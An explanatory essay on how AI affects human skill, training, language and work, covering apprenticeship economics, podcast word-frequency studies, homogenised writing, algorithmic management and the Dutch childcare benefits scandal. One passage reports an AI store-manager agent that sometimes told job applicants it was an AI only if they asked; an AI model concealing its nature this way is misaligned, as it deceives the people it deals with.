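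An AI explanation also has to be correct to help someone learn. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use "mis-skilling" to mean acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. They cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. A beginner will struggle to notice such errors, and asking follow-up questions may only lead to a more thorough understanding of the wrong answer.

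An insurer could test this on its own trainees. One group would see the software's price immediately, another would enter their own price before seeing the software's price and an explanation, and a third would learn from a senior colleague without the software. After six months, everyone would price unfamiliar roofs alone. If the second group did as well as the third, the insurer could keep the software and still train people.

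### Who pays for training

All these experiments assume that there is a trainee. AI could also prevent people from gaining skills by making it unprofitable to hire beginners.

Employers often recover the cost of training from a junior's routine work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. The junior accepts lower pay in return for learning the trade, and the firm gets its money back before a competitor can hire the junior away. If AI reviews the contracts, the junior has less to offer in exchange for training.

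The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo have modelled this bargain. *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026) explains that they assume the junior can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. The senior therefore teaches slowly, to keep the junior working for as long as that is profitable. AI does the simplest work almost for free, which raises the level juniors must reach before their work has any value. It also makes fully trained people more productive, so juniors have more to learn and are more valuable once trained.

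The outcome depends on a ratio:

*expertise leverage = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who barely outperforms AI*

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo prove that training is at least as profitable as before AI if a trained worker using AI produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who is only just better than AI. If a trained lawyer using AI produces $300,000 of work a year and such a novice produces $100,000, the ratio is 3, which meets this condition. If AI improves until a novice only just better than it produces $150,000, the ratio falls to 2, unless AI also makes the trained lawyer more productive.

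A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Let *H* be a trained person's yearly output and *r* the yearly rate at which people discount future income. The junior can leave at any time and earn what their knowledge is worth. To keep them, the senior must make sure that they always gain at least as much by staying to the end. With *s* years of training left, the most the senior can teach without losing the junior is enough to produce

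*H·e^(−rs)*

The senior keeps this output until training ends after *T* years. Its total value at the start is *H·T·e^(−rT)*, which is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. If *r* is 10%, training lasts ten years, and the junior starts at *H/e*, or 37% of a trained person's output.

Suppose that AI does all work below some level *A* for free. If *H/A* is above *e*, the junior's starting level of *H/e* is higher than *A*, so the senior loses nothing. If *H/A* is below *e*, the senior has to bring the junior up to *A* immediately and then has less knowledge left to trade for work. Training then lasts only ln(*H/A*)/*r* years, which is about seven years for a ratio of 2 and less than two for a ratio of 1.2. As AI approaches the level of a trained person, the senior's profit approaches zero, and even a small cost of hiring would end the arrangement.

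The model assumes that seniors own knowledge and hand it out. The support agents learned partly from a tool trained on their best colleagues' chats, which suggests that juniors can sometimes get expert knowledge without a senior's help. This would weaken the senior's bargaining position further, but the juniors would still learn. The model also covers one senior and one junior at a time, while *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) covers a whole economy, where technology also changes which novices learn from which experts.

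Kim reports that hiring of entry-level workers has already fallen in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, while hiring of experienced workers hasn't. The model predicts this when the ratio is low, but firms might also be hiring fewer juniors because they need less routine work done. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether firms that still hire juniors have shortened their training. Possible remedies are for juniors to agree to work for less after training, or for the government to provide loans or grants. Rayo would rather universities taught students enough general principles to start work above the level of AI.

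### Knowledge that other people rely on

People who solve a hard problem often teach others by writing the solution down or explaining it to a colleague. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* summarises a 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI agents replace people's own efforts to learn, and public knowledge shrinks as a result.

Suppose members of a programmers' forum add 1,000 solutions a year, and a fifth of the forum's solutions go out of date each year. This keeps about 5,000 useful solutions available. If members start asking AI in private and post only 400 a year, the number falls towards 2,000. Each member saves time and barely notices the effect of posting less, so nobody has much reason to go back to posting.

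Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a similar concern about customer support. The best agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Since the tool learns from those agents, later versions might have fewer original solutions to learn from. The researchers found no sign of this during the study. Agents who got a later version benefited about as much in their first month as those who got an earlier one. The forum example also assumes that only people contribute. If AI systems find new solutions and publish them, the stock could grow even while people learn less.

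Academic research depends on this kind of shared knowledge. The committee for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI makes it easier to write papers without understanding them, so it now requires a video in which an author explains the work. A good paper used to be fairly strong evidence that its authors had learned something by writing it, and the committee evidently thinks it can no longer rely on that. Tsim and colleagues mention the same problem in medicine, where a junior doctor produced a flawless patient note with AI but struggled to explain the reasoning in it.

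A video is an imperfect test, because an author can ask AI for a script and read it out. It also shows only that someone can explain a result, not that they could have found it. But preparing an explanation might teach the author something, much as follow-up questions seemed to help the programmers who had let AI write their code. Answers to questions the author hasn't seen before would be harder to fake. A senior claims handler could test a trainee this way by picking a roof the trainee has just priced and asking what would have doubled the cost.

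## Whether people are starting to talk and write like chatbots

In 2023, Žižek warned that people might come to talk like chatbots. This is easier to check than most of the inversion claim, because early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase", far more often than people did. If chatbots influence how people talk, those words should have become more common in conversation after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

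Writing is poor evidence of whether people are starting to sound like chatbots, because an email that contains "delve" may only mean that ChatGPT wrote the email. Recorded lectures have a similar problem, since speakers often read from scripts that a chatbot may have drafted. The best evidence comes from podcasts in which people talk without a script.

### Counting "delve" in podcasts

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, began by measuring which words ChatGPT prefers. They asked several GPT models to polish scientific abstracts that people had written, then counted how many of the originals and how many of the edited versions contained each word. Each word got a score:

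*score = ln(odds in edited texts) − ln(odds in originals)*

A word's odds are the share of texts that contain it divided by the share that don't. If a word appears in 1 of 1,000 originals and 100 of 1,000 edited versions, its odds have risen about 111-fold, and its score is about 4.7. "Delve" scored highest, and in one collection of abstracts GPT-3.5 raised its odds about 380-fold.

It was harder to estimate how often people would have said these words without ChatGPT. Some were already becoming more popular, so comparing their use before and after ChatGPT's release could overstate its effect. For each word, Yakura and colleagues chose other words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, and combined them into a weighted average that had closely followed the word's popularity for six years before the release. They left out close synonyms, because if people switch from "explore" to "delve",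 "explore" becomes less common too. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between the word's popularity and this average after the release.

They applied this method to 824,634 podcast episodes. Each had at least two speakers taking turns, and software trained on human ratings had classified the speech as spontaneous. The table shows how the share of episodes containing "delve" differed from what the weighted average predicted.

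| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The 44% rise has a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. When the researchers ran the same analysis on 100 comparison words, none departed from its expected path as sharply as "delve" did. The evidence is weaker outside science and technology. The rise in education podcasts was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06), the rise in the general sample was small, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common.

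Other words followed the same pattern. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after the release, 13 of them clearly. Only two clearly became less common. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no such acceleration. An unrelated trend that started in late 2022 could explain the change, but only if it involved the same words that ChatGPT tends to use.

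"Delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. OpenAI's newer models use it less, and GPT-5 uses it less than people do. Many people had also learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. Less exposure would explain a return to its old level but not a drop below it, so some speakers are probably avoiding the word. The later figures are less certain because they depend on a weighted average that the researchers fitted to data from before the release, three years earlier. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected.

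### A smaller study with mixed results

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, using the same number of episodes from before and after 2022 for each podcast. Of the 34 AI-associated words on their list, 20 occurred in the podcasts.

On average, those 20 words became about 23% more common (a log-ratio of 0.210), while 87 synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3% (0.033). Individual words varied a lot. Five of the AI-associated words rose significantly, including "surpass" and "boast". Two fell significantly, "realm" by 18% and "crucial" by 25%, though people think of both as typical of chatbots.

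"Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be due to chance. At 150 words a minute, that is a change from about once every 38 hours of speech to once every 26. Even if the rise is real, people would need a computer to notice it.

Some of the increase may be unrelated to chatbots' style. Use of "align" rose significantly, but guests on technology podcasts now often discuss aligning AI with human values. Anderson and colleagues also matched the number of episodes but not their length, and Lex Fridman's podcast grew from about 21% of the words in the earlier period to 31% in the later one. If Fridman and his guests use formal words more often than other speakers, his larger share alone would raise the average.

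Anderson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the change. They note that many of these words were already becoming more common, and compare them with "touch base" and "dude", which spread in the mid-2000s without AI. Yakura and colleagues account for earlier trends much better and have far more data. But neither study followed individual speakers or identified who used chatbots. A podcast guest might have picked up "meticulous" from ChatGPT, from an article that ChatGPT wrote, or from another guest.

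### Mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether talking with a chatbot can change someone's choice of words. In a guessing game, a chatbot described one of six pictures, and the player had to pick it out and then describe it aloud. The researchers secretly told the chatbot which word to use from pairs such as "mug" and "cup", varying the choice at random among the 496 players.

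During the game, players used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present and still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

This is good evidence that chatbots can influence people's words without their knowledge, at least for a few minutes. However, the players believed that somebody would later use their new descriptions in the same game, so they had good reason to repeat words that had just worked. The effect was smaller when the researchers asked players which word they preferred. Players chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence.

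People also adopt each other's words in conversation, and Yakura and colleagues say the chatbot's effect was about as large. On this evidence, people treat a chatbot much like any other conversation partner, so a player who says "mug" because the chatbot did has not become more mechanical.

### Similar stories and similar essays

Researchers use software to score how similar different people's texts are, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with the support agents' chats. They do this to detect whether people have started to make the same points or tell the same stories, which word counts can't show. The software usually turns each text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then compares the lists.

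The best-known early result comes from a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), it found that ideas from a language model made individual stories better but also more alike. Another early experiment, by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, found that people wrote more similar argumentative essays when they used a model. Using different companies' models may not prevent this, according to research cited in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

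The people in these early experiments could use AI only in limited ways, such as getting ideas or accepting suggested text. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people talk freely with a chatbot while they wrote. In one experiment 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 people wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half worked alone and half could use GPT-5 mini. The researchers offered half of each group a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality.

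The texts that people wrote with AI were significantly more alike in 19 of 28 comparisons. The chatbot's first drafts were much more alike than these texts, and many of the stories began with a narrator waking up somewhere. People rarely submitted these drafts unchanged. The finished AI-assisted stories were about as varied in wording as stories people had written alone, but they were still more alike in style and structure.

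The bonus for originality also made camera pitches written with AI more varied on six of seven measures. People with this bonus still consulted the chatbot but copied less of its text, and their pitches were somewhat worse technically. Stories written with AI were also more varied under this bonus, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither bonus made AI-assisted writing as varied as unaided writing.

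Jo and Raghavan also found that people with more experience of AI tended to copy more of its text. There was no sign that practice had taught them to use AI in more original ways. The link between experience and copying is only a correlation, though, and people who like the chatbot's style may use it more.

The type of prompt also affects how alike essays become. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analysed 6,875 essays and found that AI made some features more uniform and others less. The depth of the essays' arguments became more uniform with a minimal prompt (+0.47 on the study's index) or one that handed the work over to the AI (+0.52), but much more varied with a prompt that gave the AI more structure (−0.89). The study attributes the uniformity to AI pulling essays towards a certain level. Weak essays that move up towards that level would become both better and more alike.

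Employers sometimes want uniformity. An insurer would be glad if all its refusal letters explained the policy equally well and its underwriters quoted similar prices for the same risk. It would be less glad if every claims handler who tried to work out why roof claims had doubled came back with the same theory.

AI editing can also remove traces of where a writer comes from. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that having a language model rewrite research abstracts weakened the signs of each author's native language. This loss was larger than the difference between abstracts from before and after language models became common. Authors don't usually have AI rewrite everything, so the paper describes its result as an upper limit. Some authors may be pleased to lose these traces, particularly if reviewers have held their English against them.

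### After the tool is gone

All these results describe texts that people produced with AI. They don't show whether people still write more alike when they later write without it, as they would if they had become more like chatbots themselves.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, looked at writing both with AI and afterwards without it, in the same experiment that found better test scores with AI. American college students had up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without AI.

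A detector classified 22 percentage points more of the text as AI-generated when students had access to AI. A week later, the difference had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The students who had access to AI had not picked up a style that the detector could recognise.

More surprisingly, their essays were no more alike while they had AI. The average similarity between control students' essays was 0.788 (1 means identical), and access to AI changed this by only 0.003. Contractor and Reyes suggest this is because their essay questions allowed many good answers. That can't be the full explanation, because short stories allow even more, and AI made those more alike. The students may have had less room to converge, since everyone on a given topic had the same introductory reading. Another possible reason is that about 30% of those allowed to use AI chose not to.

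The absence of an effect a week later is mildly reassuring, but a single half-hour session is a weak test. A professional may read a chatbot's prose for several hours a week over many years. No experiment involves nearly that much exposure, and the podcast studies, which do cover several years, measure only single words.

Any influence may also be getting harder to detect. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, millions of people used one model with very distinctive word choices. People now use models from many companies, and GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words on Yakura's list. If people are picking up habits from current models, researchers may not know which words to count.

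### Robotoid humanness

People might also become more machine-like by presenting themselves in ways that are easier for a machine to interpret, even if they don't copy its language. Selcen Ozturkcan, Inci Toral-Manson and Jean-Paul de Cros Peronard call this "robotoid humanness" in a 2026 *AI & Society* paper about consumers who deal with chatbots and service robots. Tangermann (2026), in *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*, quotes their definition, in which people come to feel most fluent and acceptable when they are "compatible with machine legibility, machine pacing, and machine logic".

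The process has three stages. First, the customer enters an artificial social situation that invites real commitment. An insurer's chatbot might greet a customer by name and say it is sorry about the roof, and the customer answers as they would answer a person. Second, the system forms a statistical picture of the customer and reflects back a distorted version, perhaps by treating them as someone who wants short, cheerful answers. Third, the customer gradually adapts to that picture. They leave out a story about a neighbour's tree, give the facts in the expected order, and begin to think of themselves as the sort of person it describes.

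Nobody has tested this proposal. ScienceAlert describes it as entirely theoretical, with no measurements of people over time. The University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, misleadingly says that the research "has found" effects on how consumers see themselves.

In Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), Toral-Manson gives the examples of people changing how they speak to voice assistants and writing job applications to suit screening software. They may be adapting deliberately and only for as long as it is useful, much as someone speaks slowly to a tourist. They would reach the third stage only if they kept the habit in the rest of their lives. Toral-Manson also notes that writers now avoid certain words and punctuation marks so that nobody will mistake them for a chatbot, which makes them less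 like one.

As with the bank's forms, people are under less pressure to adapt to a chatbot that can cope with the neighbour's tree than to an old telephone menu. Toral-Manson worries more about relationships. Someone who tells a chatbot about their day every night may come to depend on its approval, whereas asking it about train times, even 20 times a day, is using a tool. Toral-Manson argues that human friends help people reconsider who they are by disagreeing with them and misunderstanding them.

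It isn't clear how much of this applies to work. A claims handler is paid to use software all day and probably isn't looking for its approval. The researchers suggest testing whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations with AI, and whether they change most when the AI seems most human. A claims handler might become clearer and more consistent by getting better at the job, so a test at work would also have to check whether they still noticed unusual cases.

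### Changed words and changed thinking

Anderson and colleagues worry that if people can pick up chatbots' words without noticing, they might pick up social and political beliefs too. Yakura and colleagues raise a similar question about patterns of thought. The question is reasonable, but the studies of vocabulary don't answer it. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" makes no practical difference, so people have little reason to resist it. They have more reason to resist a new opinion, which may conflict with other things they believe or annoy their friends.

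Word counts also don't capture most of what Žižek feared, which was that people would lose their sense of irony and nuance. A homeowner who calls a botched repair "meticulous work" is still being ironic, even though "meticulous" is a word ChatGPT uses especially often. To test his fear, researchers would have to check whether heavy chatbot users get worse at making or understanding ironic remarks.

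People have always borrowed language from their tools and media. The printing press helped to standardise written language, and the telephone changed how people spoke to each other. Yakura and colleagues argue that chatbots are different, because new technologies usually spread words for new things. "Prompt" became more common because people now write prompts, but nobody needs "delve" to use a chatbot. That is a real difference, although "touch base" and "awesome" also spread without naming anything new.

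Their stronger reply is that chatbot language comes from very few sources. Slang usually spreads among many speakers who each alter it a little, whereas hundreds of millions of people now talk with a handful of AI systems. Yakura and colleagues compare this to early broadcasting, when a few stations reached everyone. A company that changes its model can therefore change what a great many people read that same day. But this influence appears to have limits, since people seem to have begun avoiding "delve" once they associated it with AI.

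## Jobs in which people carry out a machine's instructions

A claims handler may notice that the software has misclassified storm damage as flood damage, know what the roof is worth, and still send the refusal because the screen offers no other option. The employer has designed the job so that the software decides and the handler carries out the decision. The handler has no automation bias and hasn't lost any skill.

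### Planning and doing

Employers organised manual work this way long before computers. In *Shop Management* (1903), the American engineer Frederick Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and given to a planning department. His best-known example, from *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), is a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded iron bars onto railway wagons. A supervisor decided when Schmidt would lift, walk and rest. By Taylor's account, Schmidt's daily load rose from 12.5 tons to 47.5, nearly four times as much, while his daily pay rose by about 60%, from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians doubt some of the story.

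In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former metalworker who had moved into publishing, claimed that employers use technology to extend this separation of planning from doing, including in offices. Doing so can reduce labor costs. Suppose a job takes eight hours, but only two of them require a skilled worker. If a skilled worker paid $50 an hour does the whole job, it costs $400. If someone paid $20 an hour does the other six hours, it costs $220.

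One of Braverman's examples was the machine tool that follows coded instructions. A skilled machinist could learn to write the code, and the technology allowed this, but employers usually gave the programming to someone else and left the machinist to load and watch the machine.

Braverman expected employers to take decisions away from staff, and he explains why they might want to, but they don't always do it. In *Industry and Labour* (1977), the economist Andrew Friedman pointed out that managers often give skilled workers a good deal of freedom, because they lose the workers' cooperation if they control them closely. We therefore have to look at particular jobs to see whether employers have taken decisions away from staff.

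### Software as a manager

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting their timing or scoring the results. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 managers. About 90% of the American firms surveyed used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

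These figures overstate how many people follow instructions from software. They count firms rather than workers, and they include firms that only use a program to draw up shifts. A European Commission survey of about 70,000 workers in 2024 and 2025 found that 37% had their working hours monitored digitally, but someone whose computer logs their hours may still make all the important decisions in their job. Neither figure is specific to offices.

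Software that divides files evenly among claims handlers probably helps everyone in the office. The handlers' position changes if the software also decides each claim, gives them eight minutes to confirm the decision, and lowers their scores for disagreeing.

### Reverse centaurs

In discussions of automation, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, such as someone driving a car. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for the opposite, a person who assists a machine. In a December 2025 speech, Doctorow gives the example of an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the cab watch the driver's eyes and mouth, and the driver loses points for looking the wrong way. The driver is there only because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

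Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), which reproduces the description of Doctorow's book, adds the example of a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code. Suppose a programmer can carefully review 300 lines an hour. If an AI agent writes 3,000 lines overnight and the manager expects approval by the end of an eight-hour day, the programmer can still reject any line but doesn't have the ten hours needed to review them all carefully.

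In May 2025, American newspapers ran a summer supplement from the publisher Hearst that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The freelance writer admitted that he had used AI and hadn't checked the list. In his column, Doctorow puts much of the blame on the assignment, because one person had to produce more than he could realistically check with care.

The same person can be a centaur, who is helped by a machine, during one task and a reverse centaur, who carries out a machine's instructions, during another. A programmer who asks a model for help with a difficult function is a centaur, because the programmer controls the pace and can ignore the answer. "Reverse centaur" is therefore a useful description of a working arrangement, but nobody has counted how many professionals work under one.

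### AI agents that hire people

AI agents have begun to hire people, though on a small scale. The website RentAHuman advertises that agents can hire people for real-world tasks, and says it has more than 787,000 profiles. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings that were public on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from this site. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, while 676 were labelled as posted by a human. The 72 came from 20 displayed names. Of the 779 listings, 404 had already been cancelled, and the listings don't show whether anyone did the work or got paid.

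On this evidence, people mainly use the site to hire other people for errands. The errands left little room for judgement. Almost half required the worker to do something in the physical world, 37% required a photograph as proof, and 31% required proof of identity.

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. According to Fortune (2026), the agent in charge of its café advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made job offers. Another agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some applicants work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, and that it sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked.

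In August 2026 one of the shop's workers lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, so none of them depends entirely on Luna.

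A smaller incident at the shop comes closer to what the inversion claim describes. In June two visitors tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee presumably knew how to make a sale, but couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Most professionals do have permission to decide, but software can still shape their decisions by supplying the materials they use. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) found this in hiring in *Resume-ing Control*. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who had all used generative AI for the work.

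Nearly all the recruiters said they made the decisions themselves. But AI often wrote the job description, the interview questions and the scoring rubric, then summarised what the candidates said. Surati and colleagues call it an "invisible architect" for this reason. One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" send on the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Another passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

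A recruitment director said his team ranked candidates inappropriately because they used an AI-written rubric without noticing that the seventh item didn't belong. The recruiters may have thought hard about how to score each person, but they hadn't considered whether the item mattered, which is also part of judgement.

Recruiters often had little choice about using AI. One company had made using it a goal for every department in the following year. However, the interviews describe people becoming less mechanical. So many applications now look perfect that some recruiters distrust them and rely on "gut instinct" or on whether someone seems to fit the company's culture. That gives individual recruiters more discretion and probably leaves more room for prejudice.

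The researchers wrote to 560 people to get 19 of their interviews, so the participants may be unusual. The study also relied on recruiters' memories and, unlike Dell'Acqua's experiment, did not test their decisions. It can't show how often an AI-written rubric changes who gets the job.

### Clinicians who approve plans

The same shift from making something to approving it happened at a five-site hospital system in North America. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 staff there for the first year in which AI drafted radiation plans for cancer patients. A plan sets how much radiation reaches the tumour and the healthy organs around it. The staff were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans.

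Planning became 15% faster, and the plans got slightly better. One dosimetrist normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, but often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. No errors resulted, and the quality stayed acceptable. But some staff feared becoming "button-pushers", and one wanted to avoid a job in which "I'm just there to sign off".

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because nobody had timed them properly beforehand and the study had no comparison hospital. The paper is also careless in places. It quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14, although its list of participants has only 12.

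The study is better evidence that a role can change without anyone deciding to change it. The clinicians kept the authority to reject the AI's plan, and a senior oncologist did so for a patient with unusual anatomy. But in routine cases, they had less and less reason to make a plan from scratch.

Some of them resisted. One made a plan without AI every week. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output and the closest guess won a free coffee. When staff asked for help, the researchers added a display of who had changed earlier plans and why. Staff said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less likely to follow it blindly. An administrator wanted anyone who would be responsible when the AI failed to have the power to veto it without retaliation.

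### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Tens of thousands of parents in the Netherlands suffered under a childcare allowance system in which software, officials and the law all played a part. The tax authority pays working parents the allowance in advance, based on their own estimates, and later reclaims anything they weren't entitled to.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

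An official who reviewed an application could ask for documents and approve it if they were in order. If something was missing, the official could do much less, because the tax authority read the law as requiring it to reclaim the whole year's allowance, however small the problem. Suppose a family had childcare costs of €14,000, received €10,000 towards them, and couldn't prove €500 of the costs. The family would have to repay the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would reclaim about €357. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials could also attribute a debt to intent or gross negligence, which shut the parents out of the normal payment plan.

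Many cases began with a fraud team's investigations of childminding agencies, not with the model. When the team suspected an agency, it treated the parents who used it as suspects too. In 2014 it stopped payments to a few hundred families linked to one agency in Eindhoven. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in this case and should compensate the parents. Palmen had used her judgement, but her managers did not follow her advice and she had no power to act on it herself.

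In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament itself and the courts. The government resigned the following month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The law and the way managers applied it caused most of the financial damage, while the software helped determine who suffered it. A parent with a missing receipt would still have faced a ruinous bill if officials had chosen files without the model. Under a proportionate rule, the family in the example would have owed €357, though foreign parents would still have faced unfair scrutiny because of the model. The officials behaved like rule-followers largely because courts and managers told them that the rule allowed no exceptions.

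### Human review as a legal requirement

European law is meant to prevent some of this by requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is based "solely" on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

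According to guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having somebody sign each decision, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court also ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A loan officer who always follows the score may therefore not provide enough human involvement to avoid the rule.

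Surati and colleagues point out that "solely" does not fit what they found in hiring well. A recruiter who chooses between candidates has plainly made a decision, even if AI wrote the rubric and summarised the interviews.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific and covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour. The list of high-risk uses also includes pricing life and health insurance, but not settling claims for roof damage. Developers must build high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed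 them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### Why review fails and who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubts that requiring human oversight achieves much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expect of reviewers with research on how reviewers behave. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use.

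Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the use, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to reject the plan. The Dutch tax authority would have had to show that officials given an unexplained score could tell honest parents from dishonest ones, and it seems unlikely that it could have done so.

Green's first conclusion is a little too pessimistic as a general rule. Dermatologists who saw AI advice changed far more of their answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and people judged a chatbot more accurately when they quickly learned whether it had been right. Review can work if reviewers have their own knowledge, time and feedback. But Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency that provides those conditions could show that its reviewers catch errors.

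When review fails, the reviewer may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice and confusing information.

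In a later case, the human operator was partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators criticised the driver, but also found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk and that the company did too little to supervise its drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Someone who is partly at fault can still be in a moral crumple zone if they take more of the blame than their share of the control justifies.

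Doctorow makes a similar argument about a radiologist who has to check an AI's readings faster than anyone could. He thinks the radiologist's real job would be to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. This plausibly describes some jobs, but responsibility doesn't always fall on the person working with the machine. In the Dutch scandal, the ministers resigned and prosecutors decided not to charge any officials.

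### The case that judgement becomes more valuable

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb expect AI to make human judgement more important. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), they describe AI as making prediction cheap. When something gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap coffee increases the demand for sugar. A decision needs a prediction of what will happen and a judgement about how much each outcome matters. Better predictions from machines increase the number of decisions in which that judgement makes a difference.

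Suppose an insurer can send a crew to strengthen a damaged roof before a storm for $1,000, and 10% of these roofs will fail without the work. Half the customers would value avoiding a failure at $5,000, and the other half at $500. If nobody can predict which roofs will fail, sending a crew prevents an expected loss of $500 for each customer in the first group and $50 for each in the second. Both amounts are less than the $1,000 cost, so the insurer has no reason to find out which group a customer is in.

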